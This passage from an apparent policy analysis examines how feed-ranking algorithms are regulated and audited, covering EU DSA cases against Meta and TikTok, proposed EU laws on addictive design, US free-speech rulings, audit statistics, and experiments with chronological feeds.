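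Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. According to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, Meta also plans a full trial and remains confident it complies with the DSA. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, but the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the court had interpreted existing EU law, not created a stricter national norm. A Supreme Court win for Bits of Freedom could therefore influence courts elsewhere.

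Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) reports that Meta now appears to follow all the orders. Finding this out took months because Meta introduced the changes in stages and tested different versions of the same screen on different people. A tester who saw the wrong screen couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach.

### Addictive design as a systemic risk

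The European Commission has used the DSA's broadest standards, Articles 34 and 35, more ambitiously, to challenge the design of platforms. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches them, and on 10 July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. Both cases concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A third set of findings, in November, covered TikTok's rabbit holes.

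The first half of each case is about what the company failed to examine. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services* (2026), TikTok's omissions include how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information on night-time use and on how optimising formats such as reels could lead to compulsive use.

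*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026), a review of the companies' published risk reports, supports part of this. Meta's reports don't treat addictive design as a separate risk. Meta says physical and mental well-being has no category of its own because it is relevant to all of them, but the reports never analyse the features that keep people scrolling. TikTok's 2023 report didn't mention excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission had opened an investigation, TikTok added a category for online well-being and listed measures such as a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. An undefined standard can therefore change a company's behaviour, at least once a regulator shows interest.

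On safeguards, the Commission found that users can easily dismiss Meta's and TikTok's screen-time tools and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system less "engagement-oriented". It asked TikTok for similar changes, with infinite scroll to be disabled "over time". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

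The DSA doesn't mention autoplay or infinite scroll, or define addictive design. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), by Julian Morgan, argues that authorities may punish a company only under a norm clear enough for the company to have known what it had to do. Nobody could have worked out from the words "reasonable, proportionate and effective" that autoplay must be off by default. The Commission could have published guidelines on such risks first, under Article 35(3), and Morgan expects the lack of them to count against the Commission in court.

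This objection is much stronger against the changes the Commission wants than against its complaint about the assessments. Article 34 requires companies to look for risks to physical and mental well-being from the design of their services. A company that has records of children using its app at two in the morning and leaves them out of its assessment can hardly argue that the law was unclear. A court could uphold a fine for this omission and still refuse to make Meta turn off autoplay.

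Any such judgment is years away. In the Commission's case against X, about seventeen months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. At that pace, TikTok would get a final decision in July 2027 and Meta in December 2027, and both could then appeal. Morgan thinks the preliminary findings are an opening offer, since a company can end a case by promising changes that the Commission makes binding. Meta has just done so in a separate case about how users report posts. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that Meta avoided a fine by promising to simplify the process, about a year after the Commission had objected. Bargaining can fix a feed sooner than a trial can, but it produces no judgment that clarifies the standard for other platforms.

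### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

Two Commission proposals from the autumn of 2026 would put more of the detailed rules into the legislation itself. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, builds on Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms, in a single sentence, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the Commission had explained that sentence in more than 60 pages of guidelines. The guidelines advise platforms to switch off autoplay for children by default and to change their recommender systems so that children don't get stuck on one kind of content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish signals such as scrolling from preferences that users state. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the European Parliament complained that they were too weak on engagement-based recommendations.

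Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the KIDS Act would make some of this advice compulsory. Article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from designing or running their services in ways that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. That is another standard, but the article also lists designs that do this, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that threaten users with losing a benefit if they don't return. A regulator who found endless scrolling on a fourteen-year-old's account would have far less to argue about than under Article 35.

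The safeguards apply to every user unless the company has established that the user is over 18. Children under 13 generally couldn't open their own accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited account that a parent supervises. National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* points out that the proposal has no exemption for small firms, and that a company could obey all of it and still breach the wider duty in the DSA. Legislators have kept that duty alongside the specific rules, presumably to cover whatever the rules leave out, so companies would get less certainty than they would from the rules alone. Many of the duties also concern default settings, which users can change, according to Mondaq's *EU Kids Act*.

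The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, covers consumers of all ages and changes what an authority has to prove. Under the current directive on unfair commercial practices, an authority has to show that a practice not on the directive's blacklist falls short of professional care and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. For an endless feed, experts could dispute whether an average person would otherwise have stopped watching. Article 5(4)(c) of the proposal makes a breach of its chapter on digital design unfair in itself, as the National Law Review explains, so the authority could skip that dispute.

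Under the proposal, if a service's design foreseeably encourages compulsive or excessive use, consumers must be able to switch off autoplay, continuous content without pauses, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for returning at set intervals, and features that simulate a personal relationship. An official can check for most of these switches with a phone. But the proposal doesn't define "compulsive or excessive", so a company could contest whether the duty applies to it as fiercely as it now contests distortion. According to the National Law Review, companies' own records are likely to settle many such arguments. A company that tested six versions of a feed and kept the one people used longest can't easily deny that it foresaw the effect.

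The proposal does little about the order of items. It would give users who can't stop watching a way to make the feed pause, but the weights that determine which video comes next would still be left to the DSA. If negotiations between Parliament and Council take the average time, the proposal's duties would begin in about the spring of 2029. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts that average at around 17 months, and the Act would apply a year after it enters into force.

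### Who has to use the switch

A right to switch something off helps only people who use it. Hardly anyone on TikTok chooses the feed without personalisation, and Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch victory by asking whether people will use the extra control they get. The best argument against relying on switches is the Commission's own finding that TikTok's timers and parental controls are inadequate because they depend on effort from the people they are meant to protect. Yet under the Commission's Digital Fairness Act, adults who can't stop scrolling would still have to find a setting.

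Critics would rather have engagement-based recommendations for minors turned off by default. *Children protection online in the EU* (2025), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, recommends this, and the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* calls for a ban on such recommendations for minors.

One argument for an opt-out is that adults want different things. Someone who uses autoplay to listen to lectures while cooking would lose it under a ban, but could keep it if the law only required an off switch. An opt-out is also easier to defend in court, as Amazon's failed challenge to Article 38 shows. Low use doesn't prove that a control has failed, because many people like personalised feeds.

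An invented example shows why the default still matters. Of 100 adults, 40 would prefer autoplay off and 60 would prefer it on, but only one in ten ever changes a setting. If autoplay starts on, 36 people have a setting they don't want. If it starts off, 54 do. Leaving it on therefore produces fewer mistakes. But the company profits from autoplay, so it will gladly show those 54 people where the switch is, and it has no such reason to help the 36. Unwanted autoplay is also the more harmful mistake, because it may keep someone watching all evening, whereas a person who misses autoplay only has to tap the screen. Both points favour having features that make stopping harder turned off by default, even where most people would prefer them on.

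The Commission takes oddly different positions on autoplay. Under the DSA, it wants Meta to turn autoplay off by default for everyone, relying on a standard that may not support the demand. In the new law, it could have made that default a clear rule, but it proposes only to give adults a switch to turn autoplay off.

Comparing Meta's users across countries could help show how much of the low use comes from preference and how much from inconvenience. Since January 2026, Meta's Dutch users have had a control that is easier to find and remembers their choice. If the share of users who choose the feed without profiling is now much higher in the Netherlands than in neighbouring countries, many users in those countries probably never made a real choice.

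### When ranking counts as speech

In the United States, a law that regulates ranking also has to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited large platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, had challenged both. The Court unanimously sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws covered. A majority also said that when a platform uses its own standards to decide which posts to show, demote or label in a feed like Facebook's, it is making an expressive product out of other people's speech, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority concluded that a state may not override those decisions to get what it considers a better balance of views.

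The majority left a large gap by writing in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent standards about content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company expresses anything when its software simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

Most real feeds both apply standards about content and predict what users will do. X's filter for violent posts applies a standard about content, so it falls within the part of ranking that *Moody* protects. X's prediction that a particular viewer will reply to a post looks more like the ranking described in the footnote. But somebody at X decided that a reply should count as much as ten likes, and the company could call that an editorial judgement. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether such a weight is speech. The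 better view is that it usually conveys very little, because users can't tell from their feeds how much a reply counts, and X described the weights as partly a correction for how often each action occurs.

The distinction affects what kind of rule a state can write. A law requiring feeds to demote misleading health posts would regulate speech because of its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must show that the law is the narrowest way to achieve a compelling aim, and few laws survive. A duty like China's to promote mainstream values would fail. A law that restricts the use of children's data in ranking, whatever the posts are about, is more likely to survive. A court might find that it doesn't regulate speech at all, or apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.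 Constitutional law therefore partly explains why New York's definition fits the harm loosely, since a definition that singled out posts about dieting would be easier to challenge.

California's law has been the main test. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the law's restrictions on addictive feeds as a whole, because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. The trade group NetChoice couldn't prove that all its members' feeds were expressive. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from children by default, because that requirement regulated content. Meta, Google and TikTok responded in November 2025 by suing over their own feeds. To win by arguing that its feed is expressive, a company has to show that its ranking reflects its own views about content, which is harder if it has told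 the public that its algorithm merely gives people what they want.

A company that claims its feed is speech could also make itself liable for harm the feed causes. American law protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, but not for what the companies say themselves. In August 2024, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it to her. Relying on *Moody*, the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so the usual protection didn't apply and her mother could sue. Other courts have disagreed about recommendations.

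European judges weigh the same interests differently. In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted that having to offer recommendations without profiling may restrict a company's expression. It found the restriction justified because it protects consumers and legislators have broad discretion to balance consumer protection against expression, according to *DSA* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. The case concerned a shop's product listings, so it doesn't settle how much protection a feed of news and opinion would get.

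American states can also avoid the constitutional question by settling. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Because the agreement avoided a trial, no court had to decide whether the state could impose those restrictions by law.

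## Checking whether an algorithm follows a rule

A settlement or statute changes a feed only if someone can find out whether the company complies. Suppose a law allows at most one in five videos in a teenager's feed to be about sadness. An investigator could check whether the platform's code contains this limit, whether teenagers' feeds stay within it, and whether teenagers are better off as a result.

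The three answers can differ. One platform's code may contain a cap that fails because the classifier misses half the sad videos. Another platform with no cap may stay under 20% for a month because few people posted sad videos. A third may keep every feed at 19% sad videos and help nobody, because the harm starts at 5%. Reading the code can answer only the first question, and sampling feeds can answer only the second. Answering the third requires comparing people whose feeds were subject to the rule with people whose feeds weren't.

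### A test that uses only inputs and outputs

In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses a system's inputs and sees its outputs, but not its code or model. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2021) designed such an audit to check compliance with rules that require a feed to treat certain people alike.

The auditor first rewrites the rule to say that the algorithm should behave similarly for x and x′, for every pair of inputs (x, x′) on a list. In one of Cen and Shah's examples, the rule is that a reader's politics shouldn't affect which articles with medical advice on COVID-19 they are shown. Each pair on the list is then a left-leaning user and a right-leaning user. The auditor can invent these users, so no personal data is needed. Some rules don't fit this form, such as a cap of one sad video in five, because they set a level for each feed and don't compare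 two users.

The auditor then runs the algorithm on both inputs and has to decide whether the two feeds are similar enough. Cen and Shah define similarity by what people do afterwards. Two feeds are similar if nobody could confidently tell, from the later decisions of two otherwise identical readers, that the inputs had differed. Because the auditor can't observe those decisions, the test uses the feeds themselves. It treats each feed as a random sample from an unknown source and estimates the source's features, such as the average political slant of its articles. The platform fails if

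(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

where θ̂ and θ̂′ are the estimates for the two feeds, r is the number of features, m is the number of items in each feed, and ε is the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept. I(θ̂), the Fisher information, measures how much a single item reveals about the source. The χ² term is a cutoff from a standard statistical table.

The test is much simpler with one feature and a known spread. The auditor calculates m × gap² ÷ (2 × spread²) and fails the platform if the result is at least 3.84, the cutoff for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose articles have slant scores from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and the two feeds average −1 and 1, a gap of 2.

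| Spread within each feed (standard deviation) | Articles per feed | Result of the formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 6.25 | Fail |
| 6 | 50 | 2.78 | Pass |
| 6 | 500 | 27.8 | Fail |

Cen and Shah prove that, as feeds get longer, the chance that their test fails a platform whose two feeds come from the same source is at most ε. With one feature, no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate catches more violations. The guarantee protects the platform better than the public, because a pass may only mean that the auditor looked at too few articles. With 50 articles and a spread of 4, the test would miss a true gap of 1.57 about half the time.

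The first two rows of the table illustrate Cen and Shah's most surprising result, that variety can reduce what a platform loses by obeying the rule. They define this loss as the platform's maximum gain without the rule, in engagement or any other measure, minus its maximum gain with it. A platform that fails the test with a spread of 4 could pass by adding articles from both ends of the spectrum to both feeds while keeping the two averages the same. The loss is zero if the platform's gain doesn't depend on the spread and it has enough varied articles to choose from. The first condition is doubtful, since many people would scroll past articles from the other side. The test also ignores the order of a feed, so a platform could put the added articles at the bottom, where hardly anyone would see them.

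The mathematics assumes that each item is drawn independently from the same source, and that this source belongs to a family of distributions the auditor has chosen. Feeds violate the independence assumption whenever the software spaces out similar posts, as X's does. The choice of features matters just as much, because if the auditor measures only slant, two feeds can pass even though one is full of false cures. Cen and Shah also leave it to others to construct the pairs. Changing a user's stated politics, but not the accounts he follows, would miss most of the information the algorithm has about his views.

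### Comparing a feed with the user's own baseline

Two users' feeds can pass a similarity test even when both are bad. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) instead compare each person's feed with a baseline feed of content that person has agreed to see. On Twitter, the baseline could be posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The platform may still add advertisements and suggested posts, as long as the whole feed's likely effect on the user's decisions stays close to that of the baseline.

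For each real or invented user, the auditor obtains both feeds, shuffles them so that neither carries a label, estimates their features and applies nearly the same formula as before. The platform fails if the difference is too large for even one user. Testing more users makes a false alarm more likely, so the auditor has to make each test more lenient. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% across 100 users, the auditor sets the rate for each test at 0.05%, which raises the cutoff in the one-feature example from 3.84 to about 12.1. The feed that failed with 6.25 would now pass, unless the auditor collected longer feeds.

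This version requires everything the earlier one did, plus access to a program that produces the baseline. A baseline is easy to produce for a network built on following people, but there is no obvious one for a feed that consists mainly of strangers' videos. Cen and colleagues acknowledge another limit. If somebody follows accounts that promote conspiracy theories, the baseline contains conspiracy theories, so the ranked feed may contain them too.

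They accept this to avoid an official definition of acceptable content, which American courts would probably strike down. Their approach does avoid one, but the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody* weakens their legal argument. If a platform expresses its own standards through its ranking, a law that keeps the ranking close to a baseline may restrict that expression.

The estimates in both audits correspond to a hypothetical "most gullible user", who believes whatever the feed contains. If the two feeds would lead even this reader to similar beliefs, they should do so for everybody. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that such a reader may be unrealistic, which would produce too many false alarms, and that a rule built around this reader could stop everyone else from gradually changing their minds. They would average the effect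 over many users instead. Averaging solves that problem but can hide severe harm to a few people.

### Test accounts, donated data and code

A regulator can rarely run a platform's algorithm on inputs it chooses. The nearest substitute is an automated account that behaves like a user and records what the platform shows it. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns to steer TikTok's For You feed towards a chosen subject.

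The program transcribes each video's sound, adds the written description, and gives the text two scores from 0 to 1, one for closeness to the subject and one for negative feeling. It then likes, watches or skips the video, and gets a larger reward the closer the next video's scores are to the target scores. If the target is 1 on both scales, a video with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 earns about 0.68, and a perfect match earns 1. The program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In one experiment, it got TikTok to show it twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account received.

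This method is good for finding out what a feed can do, but it can't show how many people get such a feed, because few users pursue one subject so single-mindedly. A program that reads only text will also miss a video whose message is in its pictures. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that small choices, such as how long an account stays on the app, can change an audit's conclusions. Platforms also change so often that findings can be out of date within weeks.

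Real users can donate their data by installing a browser extension that records their feed, or by using their right under EU law to request a copy of their data and passing it on. But an extension in a desktop browser can't record what a phone app shows, and an exported history may list the videos somebody watched but not the ones they were offered and skipped. The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to volunteer. If 1% of users get a dangerously repetitive feed, 500 randomly chosen donors would include about five of them. If those users are half as likely to donate as others, the sample would include two or three. Donated data also mix the algorithm's choices with the person's own, which is why the YouTube experiment described earlier replayed real histories through automated accounts.

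The platform's own records cover all users, including what they skipped, but the company decides what to log and how to define it. Its explanations to users can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked a feed against such explanations would be relying on an unreliable source.

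Published code has a different weakness, which is that readers can easily misunderstand what a passage does. When Twitter released its code in 2023, a rumour spread that it demoted posts about Ukraine. Sol Messing, writing for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that the passage behind the rumour applied to Spaces, Twitter's audio chat service, and didn't rank ordinary posts. Other people confused the settings for gathering candidate posts with the ranking weights. Code can still be useful evidence about a company's priorities. The same release showed that Twitter measured how changes affected Elon Musk's posts, and Twitter deleted that code soon after readers noticed it.

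An auditor cannot tell from a public repository alone whether its code produces the live feed. The company could store the exact inputs, software version and output for a random sample of real requests. The auditor could then rerun those requests and check that the results match.

### How many items an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that 12% of the videos in teenagers' feeds are about dieting, compared with 10% in adults' feeds. The standard formula for the number of videos needed from each group is

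n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, the test needs about 3,800 videos per group. Telling 10% from 20% would take only about 200 per group. If a classifier found 79% of the dieting videos and wrongly flagged no others, the measured difference would shrink, and the test would need about 5,000 videos per group.

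These figures are valid only if every video is an independent observation, but an account that gets one dieting video is likely to get more. If each account supplies 200 videos and the correlation between videos in the same feed is 0.05, the auditor needs about 11 times as many videos, or 42,000 per group, from 210 accounts instead of 20.

Personalisation increases the number of groups to compare. An auditor who wants separate answers for three countries, two sexes and four sets of interests needs 24 comparisons. With 210 accounts on each side of every comparison, that takes about 10,000 accounts. Few outsiders could run so many without the platform noticing, so outside audits are best at finding large differences. The platform's own logs contain more than enough observations to find small ones.

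### Passing the test without obeying the rule

A company that can recognise an audit can obey the rule during the audit and break it at other times. Volkswagen did this with software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A platform could treat accounts that look automated differently from ordinary ones. It could also give auditors a special interface that returns results from a copy of the algorithm that follows the rule, while users get results from the real one.

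If a platform recognises every test account and shows it a compliant feed, an auditor cannot detect a violation from the outputs, however many they collect. Recognising only some of the accounts can still make detection much harder. Suppose a compliant feed would contain 10% dieting videos and the real one contains 20%. If the platform recognises 80% of the test accounts and shows them the compliant feed, the auditor will measure 12% and will need about 3,800 videos per group, rather than 200, to detect the violation.

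The baseline audit has a related weakness. Cen and colleagues note that a platform can run the test itself and be certain of passing for a given set of users. This helps an honest company comply, but it also means the auditor has to keep the list of users secret. The Commission gave a similar reason for not publishing its TikTok tests.

Huleihel and Refael point out that a single test also lets an uncooperative platform comply only on the day of the test. Their audit runs over a long period. It models the feed as a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the one before, and adds up the differences between the platform's feed and a reference feed across many users. They prove how much data the auditor needs to tell a small total difference from a large one. But the platform supplies both feeds, so the proof doesn't protect against a company that falsifies them.

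The best defence against altered answers is to collect the same information in two ways. An auditor could compare the answers from the official interface with feeds donated by real users. If the company has altered 1% of its answers, 300 randomly chosen comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. Feeds change from minute to minute, so a mismatch may have an innocent cause, and the auditor would need the stored inputs to find out. Internal documents and employees can also reveal a deception that no outside test could detect.

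### What the DSA's auditors concluded

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors give each duty a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion, and recommend changes where the opinion isn't positive. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compares this with financial auditing, where auditors check a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious payments rather than every payment. Platform auditors, however, started with almost none of the shared standards that financial auditors have had for decades.

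The audit opinions on ranking look reassuring. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports published in late 2025. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits TikTok and other platforms.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking parameters (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
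| Let users choose and change options (Article 27(3)) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of the opinions on the recommender duties had been negative. Auditors still complained that many platforms gave too little detail about how they weight parameters.

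The Dutch case against Meta is a good reason to distrust the positive audit opinions. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, Ernst & Young (EY) found that Facebook and Instagram users could change their recommender option "at any time" and that the control was "directly and easily accessible". But in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that the apps discarded that choice when users reopened them. An auditor could have discovered this in a minute by closing and reopening an app. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, had already noted that EY's report didn't treat this behaviour as a problem.

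Holznagel traces such failures to the standard that auditors applied. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its test and added Meta's own definitions of unclear terms. Under their contract, EY would not give legal interpretations, so it never had to decide whether a choice that disappears still counts as a choice. Definitions also varied between companies. According to Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), Pinterest took "directly and easily accessible" to mean a prominent pop-up that users reach with one click, whereas Snap took it to mean tools available to all users. TikTok's definition is blacked out in the public report.

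The audits differed in their methods as much as in their definitions. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. Chapman considers this the most robust approach, though Solarova and colleagues point out that the report doesn't quantify the change. X's auditor abandoned its planned tests for lack of resources. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it couldn't establish whether the platform's controls had worked throughout the year, because the system had changed too often. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms got positive ones on evidence that was no better. If that pattern continues, auditors will learn to admit fewer of the limits of their work.

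The auditors were even more cautious about the algorithms. The law expects them to reach "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes. Yet EY expressly gives no assurance in its report on YouTube about the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work as intended, but that possibility is a reason to test them.

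### Duties under investigation

Auditors also declined to judge many duties that the Commission was investigating. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions in the first round, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had advised auditors to do this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the DSA, and he is probably right. An auditor can report what its own tests found and add that the Commission may know more. When auditors skip these duties, there is no second opinion on the areas where regulators already suspect a problem.

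X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give opinions on such duties. It found, among other failings, that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system affects systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and then hired another firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's advice. In the second round, BDO gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

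Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some other EU rules require companies to do it regularly. AliExpress also replaced its first auditor. FTI, its auditor by 2026, concluded that the company hadn't shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can usually predict which firm will be gentler. A regulator could remove that advantage by assigning the auditors and charging the platforms for them.

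The gaps remained in the 2026 reports. Scott and Jahangir found that KPMG left out some of TikTok's duties, including those to protect minors. They also found that Deloitte excluded seven areas for the online shop Shein, some of which concern how Shein explains its recommendations and lets users change them.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers check a platform without relying on an auditor the platform has hired. Paragraph 12 entitles qualifying researchers to data that are already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Paragraph 4 covers internal data. To get these data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and then requires the platform to supply what the project needs.

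Access to public data has often depended on the platforms' goodwill. Twitter raised the price of large-scale data access to about $500,000 a year shortly before it released its code in 2023, so outsiders could read part of the algorithm but few could afford to study what it did. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaking several transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers this access. For 24% of the platforms in KPMG's analysis, auditors reached no conclusion on paragraph 12, mostly because of investigations.

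Requests for internal data became possible only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. KPMG found that platforms had procedures for handling these requests but received none during the period it analysed, so the positive audit opinions on this duty are based on written procedures that had not been used. For about half the platforms, auditors marked the relevant provisions as not applicable.

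In September 2026, independent researchers were still "severely constrained" in running experiments on the large platforms, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers have turned to open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can collect data and build their own feeds. That work can show how a ranking rule affects Bluesky's users, but it can't show whether TikTok follows such a rule.

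Researchers with access to internal data could start with experiments the platforms have already run, such as the one in which TikTok had a control group without safeguards against repetition. If TikTok also asked people inside and outside that group how they felt, the answers could show whether the safeguards helped.

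## What happened when feeds were ranked by a different rule

Even a perfect audit can't establish whether a rule does any good. Since 2020, researchers have run several experiments to find out, mostly on Facebook and X and mostly to study politics. They gave some randomly chosen people a feed ranked by a new rule and left others with the old one. The new rules changed what people saw, often by a lot, but changed their attitudes little or not at all. Most of the rules also had effects that nobody could have predicted from their wording.

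### Newest posts first

The simplest ranking rule is to put the newest posts at the top. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram got a chronological feed, while others kept the usual algorithm. Meta, which owns both services, took part in the research but had no right to censor the findings.

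Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than American users in general, and those given a chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore cut daily use by about a fifth and also changed what participants saw.

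| Type of post | Average share of the feed | Change with newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease |

When Facebook feeds were sorted by date, about two more posts in every 100 came from untrustworthy sources, and one or two fewer were uncivil. A likely reason is that the ordinary algorithm promotes posts that provoke people and demotes sources with a bad record, and sorting by date removes both effects.

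After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in what they knew about politics, in how divided they were over political issues, or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

The same project tried two other rules on Facebook. Removing reshared posts cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Reshares include more material from trustworthy sources than from dubious ones. The other rule showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which supply about half of what the median user sees. It had no measurable effect on polarisation or on belief in false claims.

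The project's academic leaders suggested that three months might have been too short, that the platforms might already have had their effect over many years, or that people also get their political views from other places. Ranking may also influence attention more than judgement. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same ten posts in different positions. The odds that somebody would choose to read a post were about 40% lower when it was in sixth to tenth place than when it was at the top, so a post that 30% of people would choose at the top would attract about 20% lower down. But a post's position made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was.

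### Facebook changed its algorithm during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the Facebook experiment's comparison group, the people who kept the ordinary feed, was unstable. Around the election, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to that feed's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over chronological order.

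A rough calculation suggests that, without the emergency changes, the usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. If those changes caused the whole 24% drop and it lasted throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown about 3.4% untrustworthy content without them, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would still be 28% higher. The experiment had already run for nearly six weeks by election day, so the real figure is probably between 28% and the reported 69%. The calculation is approximate because Bagchi and colleagues defined "untrustworthy" using published ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts by accounts with at least two reports against them.

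Guess and colleagues accepted in their reply that the comparison had changed, but argued that this limits how far the results apply to other periods and doesn't make them invalid (summarised in Beckwith 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). They are right that the results are valid, because the experiment measured the difference between two feeds that people really had. But a legislator in 2026 wants to know how chronological order compares with Facebook's current algorithm, and the experiment can't show that.

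Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers registered this experiment's design in advance, and most of the 63 changes still have no public date. The 24% drop also suggests how much a platform can do when it chooses to, although other things changed after the election too. Some Facebook employees have claimed the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

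### Turning X's algorithm on and off

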